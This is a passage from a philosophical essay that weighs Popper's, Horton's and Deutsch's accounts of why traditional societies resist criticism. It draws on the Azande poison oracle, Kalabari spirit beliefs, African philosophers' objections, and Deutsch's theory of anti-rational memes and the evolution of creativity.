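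Popper's favourite example, which he developed in a 1958 lecture on the early Greek philosophers, is Thales of Miletus and his pupil Anaximander. Thales taught that the earth floats on water like a ship. On Popper's reading, Anaximander saw that this left the problem unsolved, since something would have to hold up the water, and something else would have to hold up that. He proposed instead that the earth rests on nothing and stays where it is because it is equally far from everything else, so nothing makes it move one way rather than another. He reached this idea by argument alone. If anything, observation misled him into giving the earth the shape of a drum, presumably because the ground looks flat.

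Popper was just as struck that there is no story of a quarrel between Thales and Anaximander. Anaximander was supposedly only about fourteen years younger, and must have contradicted Thales while Thales was alive. Popper says that pupils in most schools are expected to preserve the founder's doctrine, and that a pupil with a new idea either leaves as a heretic or credits the idea to the founder. Since nobody recorded a split at Miletus, Popper guessed that Thales had encouraged his pupils to improve on his ideas.

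This is a large claim to base on missing records. No writings by Thales survive, and the report that he thought the earth floated comes from Aristotle, who lived more than two centuries later. The philosopher Lansana Keita (2007), in *Horton Revisited*, also objects to the idea that science began with the Greeks. He points to Egyptian geometry and astronomy, and to the Edwin Smith papyrus, a surgical text whose medicine the historian George Sarton considered scientific, some two thousand years before Hippocrates. These are good counterexamples to the claim that nobody studied nature carefully before Thales, but weaker evidence against Popper's claim, which is about pupils openly contradicting their teachers. A surgeon could observe wounds carefully and still copy out his master's explanations unchanged. But Popper has no evidence that Egyptian surgeons did this, and he can hardly be sure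 that the habit of questioning arose only once.

Popper had better support for his claim that such a habit is fragile. The Greeks lost it, and it did not return for a very long time. The magazine Rationale (2022) reports that Popper blamed Plato and Aristotle for the loss. The habit is also hard to establish elsewhere. When Popper left New Zealand, the head of its university had just made an excellent speech condemning the neglect of research there. Popper doubted that it would do much good, because people can be convinced that they need a research tradition and still not acquire one. He compared this with an American recording of Mozart's *Requiem* whose conductor had the score but had plainly never picked up the tradition of playing it.

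Jacobs, in *Tradition in a Free Society*, compares Popper with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and finds Polanyi the deeper thinker about tradition. Polanyi held that much of what scientists or free citizens know is tacit, so they can act on it but cannot fully put it into words. A novice learns it by working beside people who already have it, and has to trust them before he can understand what they are doing. Polanyi concluded that criticism always takes place inside a framework that the critic has accepted on faith. Popper would have resisted that conclusion, though he agreed that nobody can question everything at once. He also thought criticism needs inherited ideas to work on, and said that scientists who started afresh would have got about as far by the time they died as Adam and Eve had.

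To become a critic of his own society, a universal explainer therefore also needs the second-order tradition. He has to inherit it or invent it, and others have to keep it up after him.

### The Azande poison oracle

The best-known evidence on how people protect beliefs comes from the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of what is now South Sudan in the late 1920s and published his account in 1937. The Azande believed that witchcraft caused most misfortunes, and they used oracles to identify witches. The most authoritative oracle was poison. A man who wanted to know whether a neighbour had bewitched his wife had an operator feed poison to a chicken, and he asked the poison to kill the bird if the accusation was true. He then had the test repeated on a second chicken, this time asking the poison to spare the bird if the accusation was true. The verdict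 counted only if one bird died and the other lived.

Suppose that the poison takes no notice of the question and kills each bird with the same probability *q*, whatever happened to the other. The chance of a contradictory result, with both birds dying or both surviving, is then

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which is never less than one half. Real operators could vary the dose, so the actual proportion may have been lower. Even so, the Azande must have seen the oracle contradict itself often.

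The Azande noticed when the oracle failed, and explained that somebody had gathered the wrong kind of poison, the poison was stale, the operator had broken a taboo, or a witch was interfering. Anthropologists call such excuses secondary elaborations. Each drew on another Zande belief, so that a failure of the oracle became evidence for witchcraft. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that seeing an error in one mystical notion "merely proves the correctness of another and equally mystical notion".

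Evans-Pritchard insisted that none of this came from stupidity. The Azande tested their oracles keenly and explained away the failures with great ingenuity. In his view, they reasoned "excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but could not reason against those beliefs because they had no other idiom. He consulted the poison oracle about his own household for a time and found it as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other, though tossing a coin would often have worked as well for everyday decisions.

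Zande courts also relied on the oracle for far more serious questions, in cases of adultery and witchcraft, so its errors led people to punish the innocent. This moral error rested on a factual one, as in the old defence of slavery.

The Azande also left an obvious inconsistency unresolved. They held that witchcraft is a substance in the body that sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. If so, proof that one man is a witch should imply that every man in his male line is a witch. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Azande could follow this argument but did not accept the conclusion. They asked whether a particular person was bewitching somebody at a particular time, and had little interest in witchcraft as a theory.

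All this shows how a system of beliefs can absorb counter-evidence for the year or two that an anthropologist is watching, but not that Zande beliefs stayed the same for centuries. Evans-Pritchard described associations for practising magic that had recently come from abroad. These fit Popper's remark that tribal change often takes the form of new taboos, but they hardly suggest a society closed to novelty.

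### Horton and the awareness of alternatives

Robin Horton, an English anthropologist who spent most of his career in Nigeria, used such evidence to revise Popper's theory. In *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, Horton (1967) kept the words "closed" and "open" but thought Popper had used them to cover too many contrasts. For Popper, leaving the closed society also meant moving from the collective to the individual. Horton replied that many societies value individual achievement but show no sign of developing science. He argued that these societies lack a developed awareness of alternatives to their established theories.

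Horton therefore speaks of closed and open predicaments, the positions in which thinkers find themselves. Someone in the closed predicament knows only one account of how the world works. Giving it up would leave them with none, so the beliefs are sacred and any threat to them is terrifying. Horton quotes an Ijo man whom a missionary had told to throw away his gods. The man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted them to climb a tall palm tree, "then take off our hands and let ourselves fall".

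This explains why oracles persist and why they take the form they do. Among the Kalabari of the Niger Delta, whom Horton knew best, several kinds of spirit could make a person ill. Heroes punished offences against the laws of the town, ancestors punished offences against kin, water-spirits wanted attention, and an enemy could stir up medicine-spirits. Because all these causes led to much the same illnesses, a failed cure never counted against the theory that spirits cause illness. The patient went to another diviner, who named a different spirit. If each spirit had caused its own disease, a few failed cures would have been much harder to explain. Horton adds that nobody kept a tally of successes and failures.

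Popper's argument about experiments supports Horton on the importance of rival theories. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out that a failed prediction refutes a whole bundle of assumptions without showing which of them are false. Popper answered that a good test compares two bundles that differ only in the theories at issue, which requires a second theory. A Zande who saw both chickens die knew that something had gone wrong, but he had no rival account of misfortune to compare with witchcraft, so he had little reason to doubt witchcraft itself when he could blame the poison.

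*Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* questions whether anxiety has much to do with people's failure to judge general beliefs by their results. Horton seems to assume that everyone would naturally judge them this way if fear did not prevent it. But experiments make sense only to someone who thinks that hidden causes act with mechanical regularity. The Dinka, neighbours of the Azande, sacrifice to a Divinity who may refuse, just as a king may refuse a petition without anyone concluding that there is no king. I think this argument explains the Dinka sacrifice better than the Zande oracle, since the Azande did expect good poison to give true answers.

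Horton's theory implies that open thinking should appear where people meet rival accounts of the world, which he says happens through writing, mixed cities and voyages of exploration. Without writing, each generation can adjust its beliefs a little and remember the past selectively, and nobody can check what their grandparents thought. Beliefs can then change a good deal while everyone sincerely believes they have stayed the same. Horton compares this to Grandmother's Footsteps, the children's game in which players creep forward while one child's back is turned and freeze when she looks round. Once people can read old texts, they find out that their ancestors disagreed with them. Early scripts were so hard to learn that small elites kept them to themselves, but by the sixth century BC many ordinary people in some Greek communities could read an alphabet.

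He gives trade less credit than Popper did. African traders often spoke their partners' languages, but they seldom needed to discuss what causes disease. Many also assumed that the world worked one way at home and another way abroad, so a foreigner's strange beliefs did not challenge their own. In Miletus, and later in the cities of medieval Spain, people with different theories lived side by side and made competing claims about the same world.

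Horton did not think that Westerners in general had become open. In his view, the ordinary educated person believes in atoms for much the same reason that a villager believes in spirits: the accredited authorities say so. He found the open predicament rare outside a few academic disciplines.

### What Horton gave up

Horton's article drew a great deal of criticism. In *Tradition and modernity revisited* (1982, reprinted 1993), he recalls that a few scholars agreed with him enthusiastically and that more were affronted. By then he had abandoned the sharp division between closed and open. He accepted that traditional thinkers knew more about alternatives than he had claimed, and that scientists gave up their theories less readily.

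He replaced it with contrasts in how communities organize their thinking. In the style he called consensual, people share one overarching framework and look to the ancestors as the source of knowledge. In the style he called competitive, rival schools defend different frameworks and expect later theories to be better. He traced the difference to "universal rationality operating in a particular technological, economic and social setting".

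Keita thinks this is inconsistent. If rationality is universal, he argues, people who apply it should reach similar explanations everywhere, and some explanations should prove more effective whatever the setting. He reasons from what people are able to work out to what they will conclude, which is the same inference as in step 4. Horton can answer that people's conclusions also depend on the ideas they have to reason with. Two equally good chess players will play different moves in different positions, and a person who has never met a rival theory is in a different position from one who meets several every week.

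The revision is an improvement because awareness of alternatives was never quite enough. The Spartans had it, and their society was still closed. A competitive community also has people who gain by showing that the prevailing view is wrong, and others who will listen to them.

### Doubters in traditional societies

Anthropologists doubted Popper's picture of tribal societies from the start. A former student of both Popper and the anthropologist Raymond Firth recalls, in *open societies and closed minds*, that Firth and his colleagues found Popper's account of tribal life too rigid. They had reason to doubt it, because Popper wrote that tribal institutions can "never become objects of critical consideration", and a single counterexample would refute that. The Plains peoples, who had seasonal chiefs, are probably a counterexample.

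The American anthropologist Paul Radin had already argued in *Primitive Man as Philosopher* (1927) that every society contains a few people inclined to speculate. He drew on his work with the Winnebago of Wisconsin to show that some Winnebago questioned what their neighbours took for granted. If Radin was right, Evans-Pritchard's claim that a Zande "cannot think that his thought is wrong" is not true of traditional societies in general.

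But doubt does not always spread. Quesalid, a Kwakiutl man from the Pacific coast of Canada, told the anthropologist Franz Boas that he had trained as a shaman to expose the shamans as frauds. They taught him to hide a tuft of down in his mouth, bloody it by biting his tongue, and present it as the illness he had sucked out of the patient. His patients recovered, other shamans' methods looked even worse to him, and he became a famous healer. He had found the error, but nobody he could have told would have acted on it.

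Many Azande thought that most witch-doctors were cheats, and this scepticism protected their belief in the practice itself. When a cure failed, they could easily explain it by doubting the witch-doctor instead of the practice. Thinking that most were cheats also implied that some were honest.

African philosophers objected to Horton's comparison. Kwasi Wiredu, from Ghana, pointed out that Horton had compared the beliefs of ordinary Africans with those of Western scientists. A fair comparison would use the beliefs of ordinary Westerners, many of whom also believe in spirits. Paulin Hountondji, from Benin, attacked the assumption that everyone in an African society shares one philosophy, which an outsider can write down on their behalf. An anthropologist who asks what "the Azande" believe is unlikely to record their disagreements.

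From the 1970s onwards, the Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka looked for disagreement by interviewing elders with little or no Western schooling. He found some who only explained the wisdom of their people and others who also criticized it. His interviews show that people can criticize their traditions without formal training in philosophy. They are weaker evidence about the distant past, because the elders had grown up under colonial rule, with missionaries and foreign courts nearby, and Horton's theory would lead us to expect critics in those conditions.

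Keita adds that traditional religion is a poor counterpart to science, since its main purpose is communion with ancestors and gods. He would compare science with African technology, such as iron smelting, in which people learned from results even when they surrounded the work with ritual. He also observes that a villager who finds a traditional cure ineffective and a modern medicine effective will tend to switch. Keita means this as a point about induction, but it also supports Horton, because the villager who had made excuses for one diviner after another stops doing so once a better treatment is available.

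### How scientists protect their theories

Horton, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, admits that scientists make excuses too. A researcher whose theory fails a test may blame dirty apparatus or a misread meter, rather like the operator of an oracle. Polanyi went further in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), using the Azande to illustrate how scientific beliefs stay in place. Objections arrive one at a time, and the believer answers each from the rest of his system. No single objection is enough to overturn the system, and because each is set aside once answered, they never add up to the beginnings of a rival view.

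The scientists are often right to do this. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, reported that Mercury strayed as well, and again proposed unseen matter. Astronomers searched for a new planet for decades, and some believed they had seen it, but it did not exist. Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until 1915, when Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

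Much like the Azande, astronomers spent more than fifty years explaining a failure by something invisible that their theory allowed for. Their situation differed in two ways. They had published the size of the discrepancy, so it was still there for Einstein to explain, whereas the Azande dealt with each failure of the oracle and forgot it. And a physicist who could explain the discrepancy with a new theory stood to become famous.

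### Minds, beliefs or situations

"Closed" is a poor description of the minds of people in traditional societies. The Azande were as ingenious as anyone in working out what their beliefs implied, and the villagers in Keita's example changed their treatment when they met a better one. According to Horton, most people in scientific societies also take their theories on authority. Nothing in the evidence suggests that people in traditional societies were less able to criticize, so it doesn't count against step 1 of the universal-explainer argument.

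The word fits beliefs better. A theory that assigns one illness to four kinds of spirit is harder to refute than one that gives each spirit its own disease, whoever holds it. But the same belief can be more exposed to criticism in one place than in another. Astronomers eventually gave up the theory they could save by inventing a planet, even though it had become no easier to refute.

The word "closed" is therefore best used mainly of situations. People are in a closed situation to the extent that they know of no rival account, keep no record of failures, and have nobody around them who would welcome criticism. A society can then be closed about witchcraft and open about fishing nets, and the same person can move between the two within a day. This usage also implies that *p* is a property of a society at least as much as of its members.

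There is less evidence about morals than about illness, because anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's generation recorded how people explained misfortune in far more detail than how they argued about fairness. An open situation also doesn't guarantee moral progress. Popper notes that Athenian democracy still depended on slavery.

Horton's theory is also incomplete. Ignorance of alternatives explains why a Zande went on trusting the oracle, but meeting alternatives often made people more hostile to them. Horton describes how, in late medieval Europe, decades of contact with other world-views tended to give way to decades of persecution. He attributes the persecution to people whom the contact had not yet changed, and who still saw any rival belief as a threat of chaos. That may explain their fear, but a society that stifles criticism for a hundred generations must also have some way of teaching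 each new generation to be afraid. Deutsch tried to explain this with his theory of anti-rational memes.

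## Deutsch's theory of static societies

Deutsch answers the question Horton left open by proposing that customs evolve. Every custom exists in many slightly different versions, and the versions that last are the ones people hand on most faithfully. He thinks these are often the versions whose holders raise children to fear doing anything else. Nobody has to plan this, and the result may be bad for everyone. Deutsch worked out the theory in *The evolution of culture*, the 1994 essay that became chapter 15 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. Chapter 16 deals with an awkward consequence of the theory, that people must have evolved creativity at a time when they hardly innovated.

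### How an idea passes from one mind to another

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea that affects its holders' behaviour and may pass to other people. Holders may be unable to put a meme into words. Deutsch's examples include skills, expectations and emotional preferences, and he begins his essay with the psychological scars people carry from British boarding schools.

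For a meme to reach a new mind, somebody has to act on it, because nobody can look directly at the ideas in another person's brain. The learner then has to guess which idea lies behind the behaviour and check the guess against whatever the other person does next. A gene has only one form, but Deutsch says a meme has a brain form and a behaviour form, each of which gives rise to the other (quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, Eliason's notes on the book).

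Deutsch describes this cycle as two rounds of selection. A custom lasts another generation only if its holders behave in ways that teach it and the learners then prefer it to every alternative they can think of. Most ideas do not meet both conditions. A child who inherits the genes for brown eyes will have them, but may understand a custom and still reject it or improve on it. Most of the ideas in a child's mind are the child's own variations on what adults do, and one of them may go through thousands of revisions before the child acts on it. Schools teach algebra to nearly everyone, and Deutsch observes that if teaching were enough, nearly every adult would now be a proficient algebra teacher.

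If a custom has a chance *f* of passing unaltered from one generation to the next, its chance of lasting *n* generations unaltered is *f*ⁿ. When *f* is 99 per cent, the custom has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred generations. When *f* is 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent, so a small difference in fidelity has a large effect on what survives. The formula treats each generation as a single learner, but real children can correct one adult's mistakes by watching others. Deutsch nevertheless thinks ideas are harder to preserve than genes, because people can quickly and deliberately redesign a whole custom, while genes mutate at random.

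A custom can last without benefiting anyone. Deutsch explains why with an imaginary species of bird that would be most numerous if all its members nested in April, when food is plentiful. Birds that nest in March get the best sites, so their genes spread, and the population shrinks. In the same way, one version of a custom can displace another within a society and leave everybody worse off. Deutsch doubts that competition between societies corrects this, because when a society falls, its ideas usually survive among other people.

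### Why lasting sameness needs explaining

If people constantly revise their ideas, a custom that stays the same for a hundred generations is surprising. Deutsch asks us to imagine an ordinary, conforming member of such a society who has one good idea in a lifetime, such as a slightly easier way of growing food or a small change in how husbands treat their wives. If the idea makes life better, the inventor and everyone who hears of it have every reason to pass it on. If only one person in a hundred had such an idea, a society with a thousand people in each generation would make a thousand improvements in a hundred generations, and each would suggest others. Since nothing like this happened, Deutsch concludes that "no such idea is thought of in the first place".

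That doesn't follow, because people may have had the ideas and then lost them, as happened with Still Bay points. If the problem in the Stone Age was mostly keeping ideas, a theory of why nobody had any explains the wrong thing. Deutsch's argument is stronger for moral ideas. Treating a wife or a child more kindly needs no special materials and takes little skill to learn, so it is harder to see how a whole society could forget it. But nobody knows how often such ideas occurred to people before writing.

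### Punishment and upbringing

Deutsch says that every static society punishes people who depart from custom, through its own version of a secret police, an Inquisition or a headmaster. But once people have an idea they prefer, it is hard to stop them from spreading it and almost impossible to stamp it out. He therefore calls punishment a "secondary, mopping-up operation", used against the few new ideas that get past the main defence.

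A static society's main defence against heresies is an upbringing that keeps people from having them. It has to start in childhood, because adults may already have begun to spread their heresies and because it works best on the young. Deutsch believes the method is coercion, by which he means making children do things, or not do them, against their will. He adds that the rest of his argument does not depend on this.

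The damage has to be precise, leaving children able to repeat their parents' complicated behaviour and teach it to their own children, but unable to refrain from it. Religious parents may teach a child to feel guilt and fear the supernatural, and the child later suffers great distress for straying. Some people stop believing the doctrine but keep performing the rituals. Many who no longer believe still give their children a religious education, so the practice survives for another generation. Deutsch sees something similar in parents who answer a child's "why?" with "because I say so". The child grows up and gives the same answer, without realizing that it is the full explanation.

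Parents don't need to understand why any of this works. Deutsch imagines a hobgoblin so frightening that children who fear it grow up to frighten their own children with it. The hobgoblin stories that happen to match real weaknesses of the human mind will last longest. The surviving stories therefore contain accurate knowledge about children's fears, even though no storyteller could explain the effect. It even helps that the hobgoblin doesn't exist, because a real menace, such as a wolf, has limits, and people can learn to fight it.

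If Deutsch is right, the chance per generation of correcting an error, *p*, tends to fall over time in a static society. Whenever somebody happens on a version of a custom that discourages doubt a little better, more people pass it on unchanged, and it replaces the older versions. The theory doesn't specify how fast *p* falls. If it halves every generation, as in the earlier example, the error may well be permanent. If it falls more slowly, so that *p* in generation *n* is 1/(100*n*), somebody is certain to correct the error eventually, but the error has an even chance of lasting nearly a million trillion trillion generations.

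### The poisonous fruit

Deutsch uses the term "anti-rational memes" for customs that survive by disabling criticism in this way. Rational memes survive because people examine them and find them true or useful. "Useful" here covers anything that makes people want to adopt an idea, such as being funny, beautiful or morally right.

Deutsch argues that a static society can tolerate very few rational memes, even though its people need to know many true things. His example is the idea that a certain fruit is poisonous. People who understand this will want to remember it and tell others, because it saves lives. But some will also realize that the fruit would poison their enemies. Others will discover that small doses are pleasant, or that the poison works as a medicine. Each discovery changes the society and may lead to further changes.

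A taboo keeps people away from the fruit without these side effects. A child who believes that the fruit belongs to an angry spirit is as safe as one who knows it is poisonous, but has no reason to wonder what a small dose would do. Deutsch says that ritual and taboo control most eating in static societies. This preserves some useful truths but hides the reasons for them, so nobody can improve on them. A false belief may cause no instability; Deutsch remarks, for example, that nobody will ever revolutionize the church by finding a way to bottle the Holy Spirit.

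The example is less convincing than it first appears. San hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with a poison from beetle larvae. They know how to prepare it and what it does, but this knowledge did not lead to a cascade of inventions. Deutsch accepts that some ideas in a static society survive because people like them as they are, but he says there cannot be many. Arrow poison and the iron smelting that Keita mentions suggest that there were many. People may understand an idea well and still find few new uses for it if their way of life offers few.

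Deutsch thinks each kind of meme does best in the sort of society it helps to create. People who adopt an idea because they understand it can apply it to new problems, and every success changes their society. Change harms anti-rational memes because the fears that sustain them evolved to suit the old circumstances. For example, a custom that keeps wives obedient because they would otherwise starve weakens once women can earn a living, and trial and error over many generations is too slow to repair it.

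Rational memes survive change because people with different aims keep finding them useful. Isaac Newton published his mechanics in Latin and in his own notation. Later physicists restated it in other languages and with new concepts such as gravitational potential, and they changed how they taught it from decade to decade. Physicists today regard it as only an approximation. Deutsch thinks the knowledge has survived these changes because it contains deep truth.

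### The privileged few and the Enlightenment

A society that prevented all new ideas would not last long, because it would meet problems that its customs did not cover. Deutsch says that every long-lived static society has therefore let a small class of people, usually the rulers but sometimes priests or scholars, keep a little creativity. They use it to solve problems, which helps the society survive, and to protect their own privileges. The risk is that one of them will think of something disruptive. According to Deutsch, virtually all successful revolutions from within static societies began with the ideas of such a privileged person rather than among the people who suffered most.

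Static societies do change, but so slowly that their members don't notice the changes and so can't resist or reverse them. Horton compares this to Grandmother's Footsteps, a children's game in which players creep forward and are sent back only if they are seen moving.

Deutsch thinks the Enlightenment was the lasting escape from static societies. He uses the word for the gradual replacement of anti-rational memes by rational ones, which he thinks began well before the eighteenth century. He guesses that the discoveries of Galileo and Newton made it irreversible, because they were so useful that defenders of older ideas could not get rid of them, and they set off many further changes. New laws mostly came later, after people had changed their minds.

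Deutsch considers this process incomplete and unstable. People torn between religious faith and scientific reasoning pass neither on reliably, because they doubt the doctrine too much to insist on it but are too attached to it to let their children judge it freely. Revolutionaries who overthrow a tyrant still hold ideas they learned in the tyrant's society. Old customs also contain knowledge that people need. Moral principles, for instance, have mostly come to us as part of a religion, and people who give up the religion may have to discover the reasons for the principles themselves. He therefore advises replacing anti-rational memes bit by bit.

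This explains how a society keeps changing once it has plenty of rational memes, but not why one society acquired them when others failed. By Deutsch's own account, all long-lived static societies had a privileged few, so having some creative people at the top cannot explain why Europe was different. Popper's tradition of criticism is a better candidate, but somebody had to start that tradition and keep it going in a society that, according to the theory, was very good at suppressing criticism.

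### Why creativity evolved

Chapter 16, *The Evolution of Creativity*, starts from the puzzle of why creativity evolved. It must have helped our ancestors leave descendants, or it wouldn't have evolved. But if they lived in static societies, they hardly ever used it to invent anything. Natural selection cannot favour an ability for benefits that arrive a hundred thousand years later.

Deutsch connects this with the puzzle of how people copy ideas that they cannot see. A parrot copies sounds without knowing what they mean. An ape can learn a sequence of actions from another ape, but only if it already recognizes each action, and it learns from statistics which actions go together without finding out why the sequence works. People acquire ideas differently. For example, a law may require people to behave reasonably, but nobody can define "reasonable" precisely enough for a stranger from another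 culture to apply it. A newcomer has to guess its meaning from a few cases, then test and correct the guess.

This guessing and correcting is what Deutsch means by creativity. He concludes that people first used creativity to acquire existing knowledge, and that the ability to create new knowledge came with it, because both tasks need the same mechanism. More creative people would have been better at conforming, because they were better at working out what their elders meant and so learned more skills and broke fewer rules.

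The psychologist Susan Blackmore had already proposed that human brains grew because of memes. Once our ancestors could imitate, she argued, some of the things they imitated helped them survive, so genes for better imitation spread. *Memetics* (2023) quotes Deutsch as saying that her idea that brains evolved to replicate memes "must be true". But he denies that people replicate memes by imitation, because a learner has to know the idea behind a behaviour before knowing what would count as imitating it.

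If this is right, a long period without innovation doesn't show that the people of the time lacked creativity. That supports Deutsch's guess that *Homo erectus* may already have been a universal explainer. But for the same reason, we can hardly tell from the archaeological record whether he is right. A million years of similar hand-axes could be the work of people who used their creativity to conform, or of people who learned by a more elaborate version of what apes do.

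### Is creativity disabled or diverted?

Chapter 16 appears to contradict the 1994 essay. The essay speaks of breaking people's spirits, and says that static societies "disable the source of new ideas, human creativity". But if children need creativity to learn their society's customs, as the chapter says, then a society that literally disabled their creativity would raise people who could not learn their own language, and it would lose its customs within a generation.

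The essay itself suggests a solution, since it says that the loss of creativity cannot be indiscriminate. The book says that anti-rational memes suppress criticism selectively, so somebody with a bigoted outlook, for instance, can function normally in other respects. In a later online discussion, Deutsch added that people find some ideas hard to give up merely because much else depends on them, as with the idea that gravity is a force. With anti-rational memes, by contrast, "creativity is engaged to keep them in place", and even thinking about violating one is painful.

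In this version, static societies divert creativity more than they disable it. Children use it to work out what adults expect of them, and adults use it to find reasons to carry on as before. This fits the Azande much better than the 1994 wording does, because they were inventive in explaining away their oracle's errors.

It also helps explain how people can use their disabled creativity to repair itself, a question that troubled some of Deutsch's followers. Taking Children Seriously, a movement Deutsch helped to found, opposes coercing children. Its *How can I overcome the antirational memes disabling my creativity* answers that people cannot force themselves out of an anti-rational meme, but can sometimes loosen its hold by understanding it. They could not do this if their creativity were totally impaired.

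The two accounts can be reconciled, but the reconciled theory explains less. According to the 1994 essay, people in static societies largely fail to think of ways to improve their lives. General damage to creativity would explain this, but selective damage would explain it only if every part of life, from farming to marriage, had its own anti-rational meme. The selective version is also harder to test, because anything clever that people in a static society do can be counted as creativity that their upbringing left alone.

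### Do people really copy memes?

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber granted that memetics, the study of culture in terms of memes, is attractively simple, but denied that people generally copy ideas from one another. He argued that something is a copy only if it gets its resemblance to the original from the original. When one person's laughter sets off another's, the two laughs are alike, but the second person didn't learn how to laugh from the first. Or suppose somebody quickly draws a slightly crooked five-pointed star and asks you to do the same. You will probably draw a straighter one, because you already know what a star is, and much of the resemblance between the two drawings comes from that knowledge.

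Deutsch agrees that learners rebuild ideas for themselves and don't copy behaviour directly. The disagreement is over whether what they rebuild depends enough on the original for natural selection to work on it. His test is to change something and see whether the change persists. If you dye a peacock's tail red, its chicks will not have red tails. But if the members of a religion start painting their children's foreheads red and tell them it is a duty, the children may do the same to their own children, and so on. The custom would then depend on what the previous generation did, which is all that Deutsch's theory requires.

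Only some customs would pass this test. If a storyteller gives a ghost an odd feature that doesn't fit people's usual ideas of ghosts, listeners may drop it within a few retellings. The story stays the same because people with similar minds keep changing it back in similar ways. Sperber's objection matters here because such a belief can last for thousands of years without anyone disabling other people's critical faculties. A fear of spirits might be widespread simply because people find spirits easy to believe in.

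Memetics has also fared badly as a science. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja 2020) reports that the *Journal of Memetics* published only 41 original studies between 1997 and 2005, then closed for lack of good submissions. Memeticists had spent much of their effort arguing about what memes are and where they exist. Researchers in a rival field, gene-culture coevolution, studied cultural traits without insisting on separate gene-like units, and they built testable models. Deutsch's main claim would still hold in their framework, since they accept that a harmful custom can spread, and he needs only customs that differ in how well they discourage their own revision. But he ended his essay by calling for a mathematical and empirical science of memes, and he has offered only a theory with examples.

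### How to recognize an anti-rational meme

Another danger is circularity. If we call a custom anti-rational because it lasted, we cannot then explain why it lasted by calling it anti-rational. The essay comes close to this when it argues that a society static for generations cannot have contained many rational memes.

But Deutsch offers other signs. A custom deserves suspicion if people repeat it accurately across generations, and more suspicion if it frustrates their own aims or continues after its official justification has gone. Age alone is not enough, since Newton's mechanics is old too. Deutsch told Angus Colwell of the *Spectator* in 2025 that antisemitism is at least 2,500 years old and returns in modified terms every couple of generations. That fits his last sign well, because the hostility continues while the reasons people give for it change.

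Deutsch's best worked example is the teaching of Latin in British private schools. Latin was once an international language, which explains why schools began to teach it but not why they continued. He says the lessons must have left former pupils either enthusiastic enough about Latin to want it for their children, or distressed at the thought of their children going without it. Few stayed interested in Latin after school, so he tentatively infers distress.

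This inference doesn't rely on how long the practice lasted, but the practice may have a simpler explanation. Until about 1960, Oxford and Cambridge required Latin for entry, so even parents who hated the subject had good reason to make their children learn it. After the universities dropped the requirement, far fewer pupils took it. If distress had kept Latin going, we would expect parents to have kept insisting on it. Showing that a meme is anti-rational therefore requires ruling out ordinary incentives as well as enthusiasm. A villager who follows a custom because her neighbours would otherwise refuse to help with her harvest may still have her full ability to criticize.

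Percival (2012), in *The Myth of the Closed Mind*, doubts that any idea can disable criticism in the way Deutsch describes. Percival is a follower of Popper and thanks Deutsch for criticism of his argument. He says that people cannot choose what to believe, so someone who grasps a sound argument cannot decide to be unmoved by it, just as nobody can decide to believe that the moon is made of cheese. In his view, people can't help correcting their errors once they notice them, and they often can't help noticing them. He concludes that criticism can bring down even the most menacing ideologies, though they may do great harm first.

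If that were true of moral errors, it would be most of what step 4 needs. But Percival concedes that people can decide not to listen to an argument, and in a static society they may never hear one. His case also concerns beliefs, whereas Deutsch's examples are mostly of behaviour. Parents who have lost their faith but still give their children a religious education have corrected their belief, as Percival says they must, without changing what they do.

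### Inventive societies before the Enlightenment

Deutsch says that only our society has ever changed fast enough for its members to notice. In the conversation with Colwell, he repeated that nobody before the Enlightenment experienced progress, though a good king might sometimes follow a bad one. He recognizes some brief exceptions, such as ancient Athens. Glendinning, blogging about the book, calls them "near-misses" and mentions the humanism of Florence under the Medici, which the friar Girolamo Savonarola ended in the 1490s.

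The physicist Michael Berry, in a 2011 review of the book, asked how Deutsch would classify medieval Islamic societies and the earlier cultures of India, where scholars made discoveries in optics and mathematics that Europeans repeated centuries later. The question is a good one, because Ibn al-Haytham, working in eleventh-century Cairo, wrote a book on the contradictions in the astronomy of Ptolemy, the greatest authority on the subject, and advised readers to attack whatever they read from every side. His advice is a very clear statement of what Popper called a critical tradition.

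China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is at least as difficult for Deutsch's theory. Its people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the ship's compass. Somebody born in Sichuan around 1000 could have used heavy iron coins as a child and government paper money in old age. Some people almost certainly noticed such changes within their lifetimes.

A defender of the theory might say that these societies don't count because their inventiveness didn't last. But the Song dynasty lasted more than three centuries, or about 13 generations, and only about 16 generations have passed since Galileo first turned a telescope on the sky. If 13 generations are too few to make a society dynamic, we can't yet be confident about our own. A better argument is that Song techniques changed while the moral and political order stayed fixed. The requirement that candidates for office master the Confucian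 classics gives this some support. Yet officials also argued bitterly in the 1070s over Wang Anshi's reforms of taxes and farm loans, so they plainly did not regard all government policy as beyond criticism.

Berry suggests that inventiveness faded in the Islamic and Indian cases because brilliant individuals had too few colleagues to work with. In China, the Mongols conquered the Song state. Neither explanation involves how parents treated their children. These cases suggest that people escaped stasis more often than Deutsch allows, and that a society can lose its inventiveness for reasons his theory doesn't cover.

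### Testing the claim about upbringing

Deutsch's view of child-rearing is controversial because most parents and psychologists think some coercion is harmless or necessary. Some people who accept the rest of the theory also dispute it. In the online discussion, another member argued that anti-rational memes can spread without any coercion by the teacher. For example, someone might painlessly pick up the expectation of marriage and suffer for it only years later, when they haven't married and are lonely. Preachers can also win converts by being kind. Deutsch was sceptical and asked where the deeper entrenchment would then come from.

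Deutsch's theory predicts that the societies that changed most slowly should be hardest on their children's independence. The available evidence suggests the opposite. In 1959, Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared child-rearing in about a hundred societies and found that farmers and herders put more weight on obedience, while hunters and fishers put more on self-reliance. Hunter-gatherers such as the !Kung of the Kalahari seldom punish their children. Yet people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of the long period that Deutsch wants to explain.

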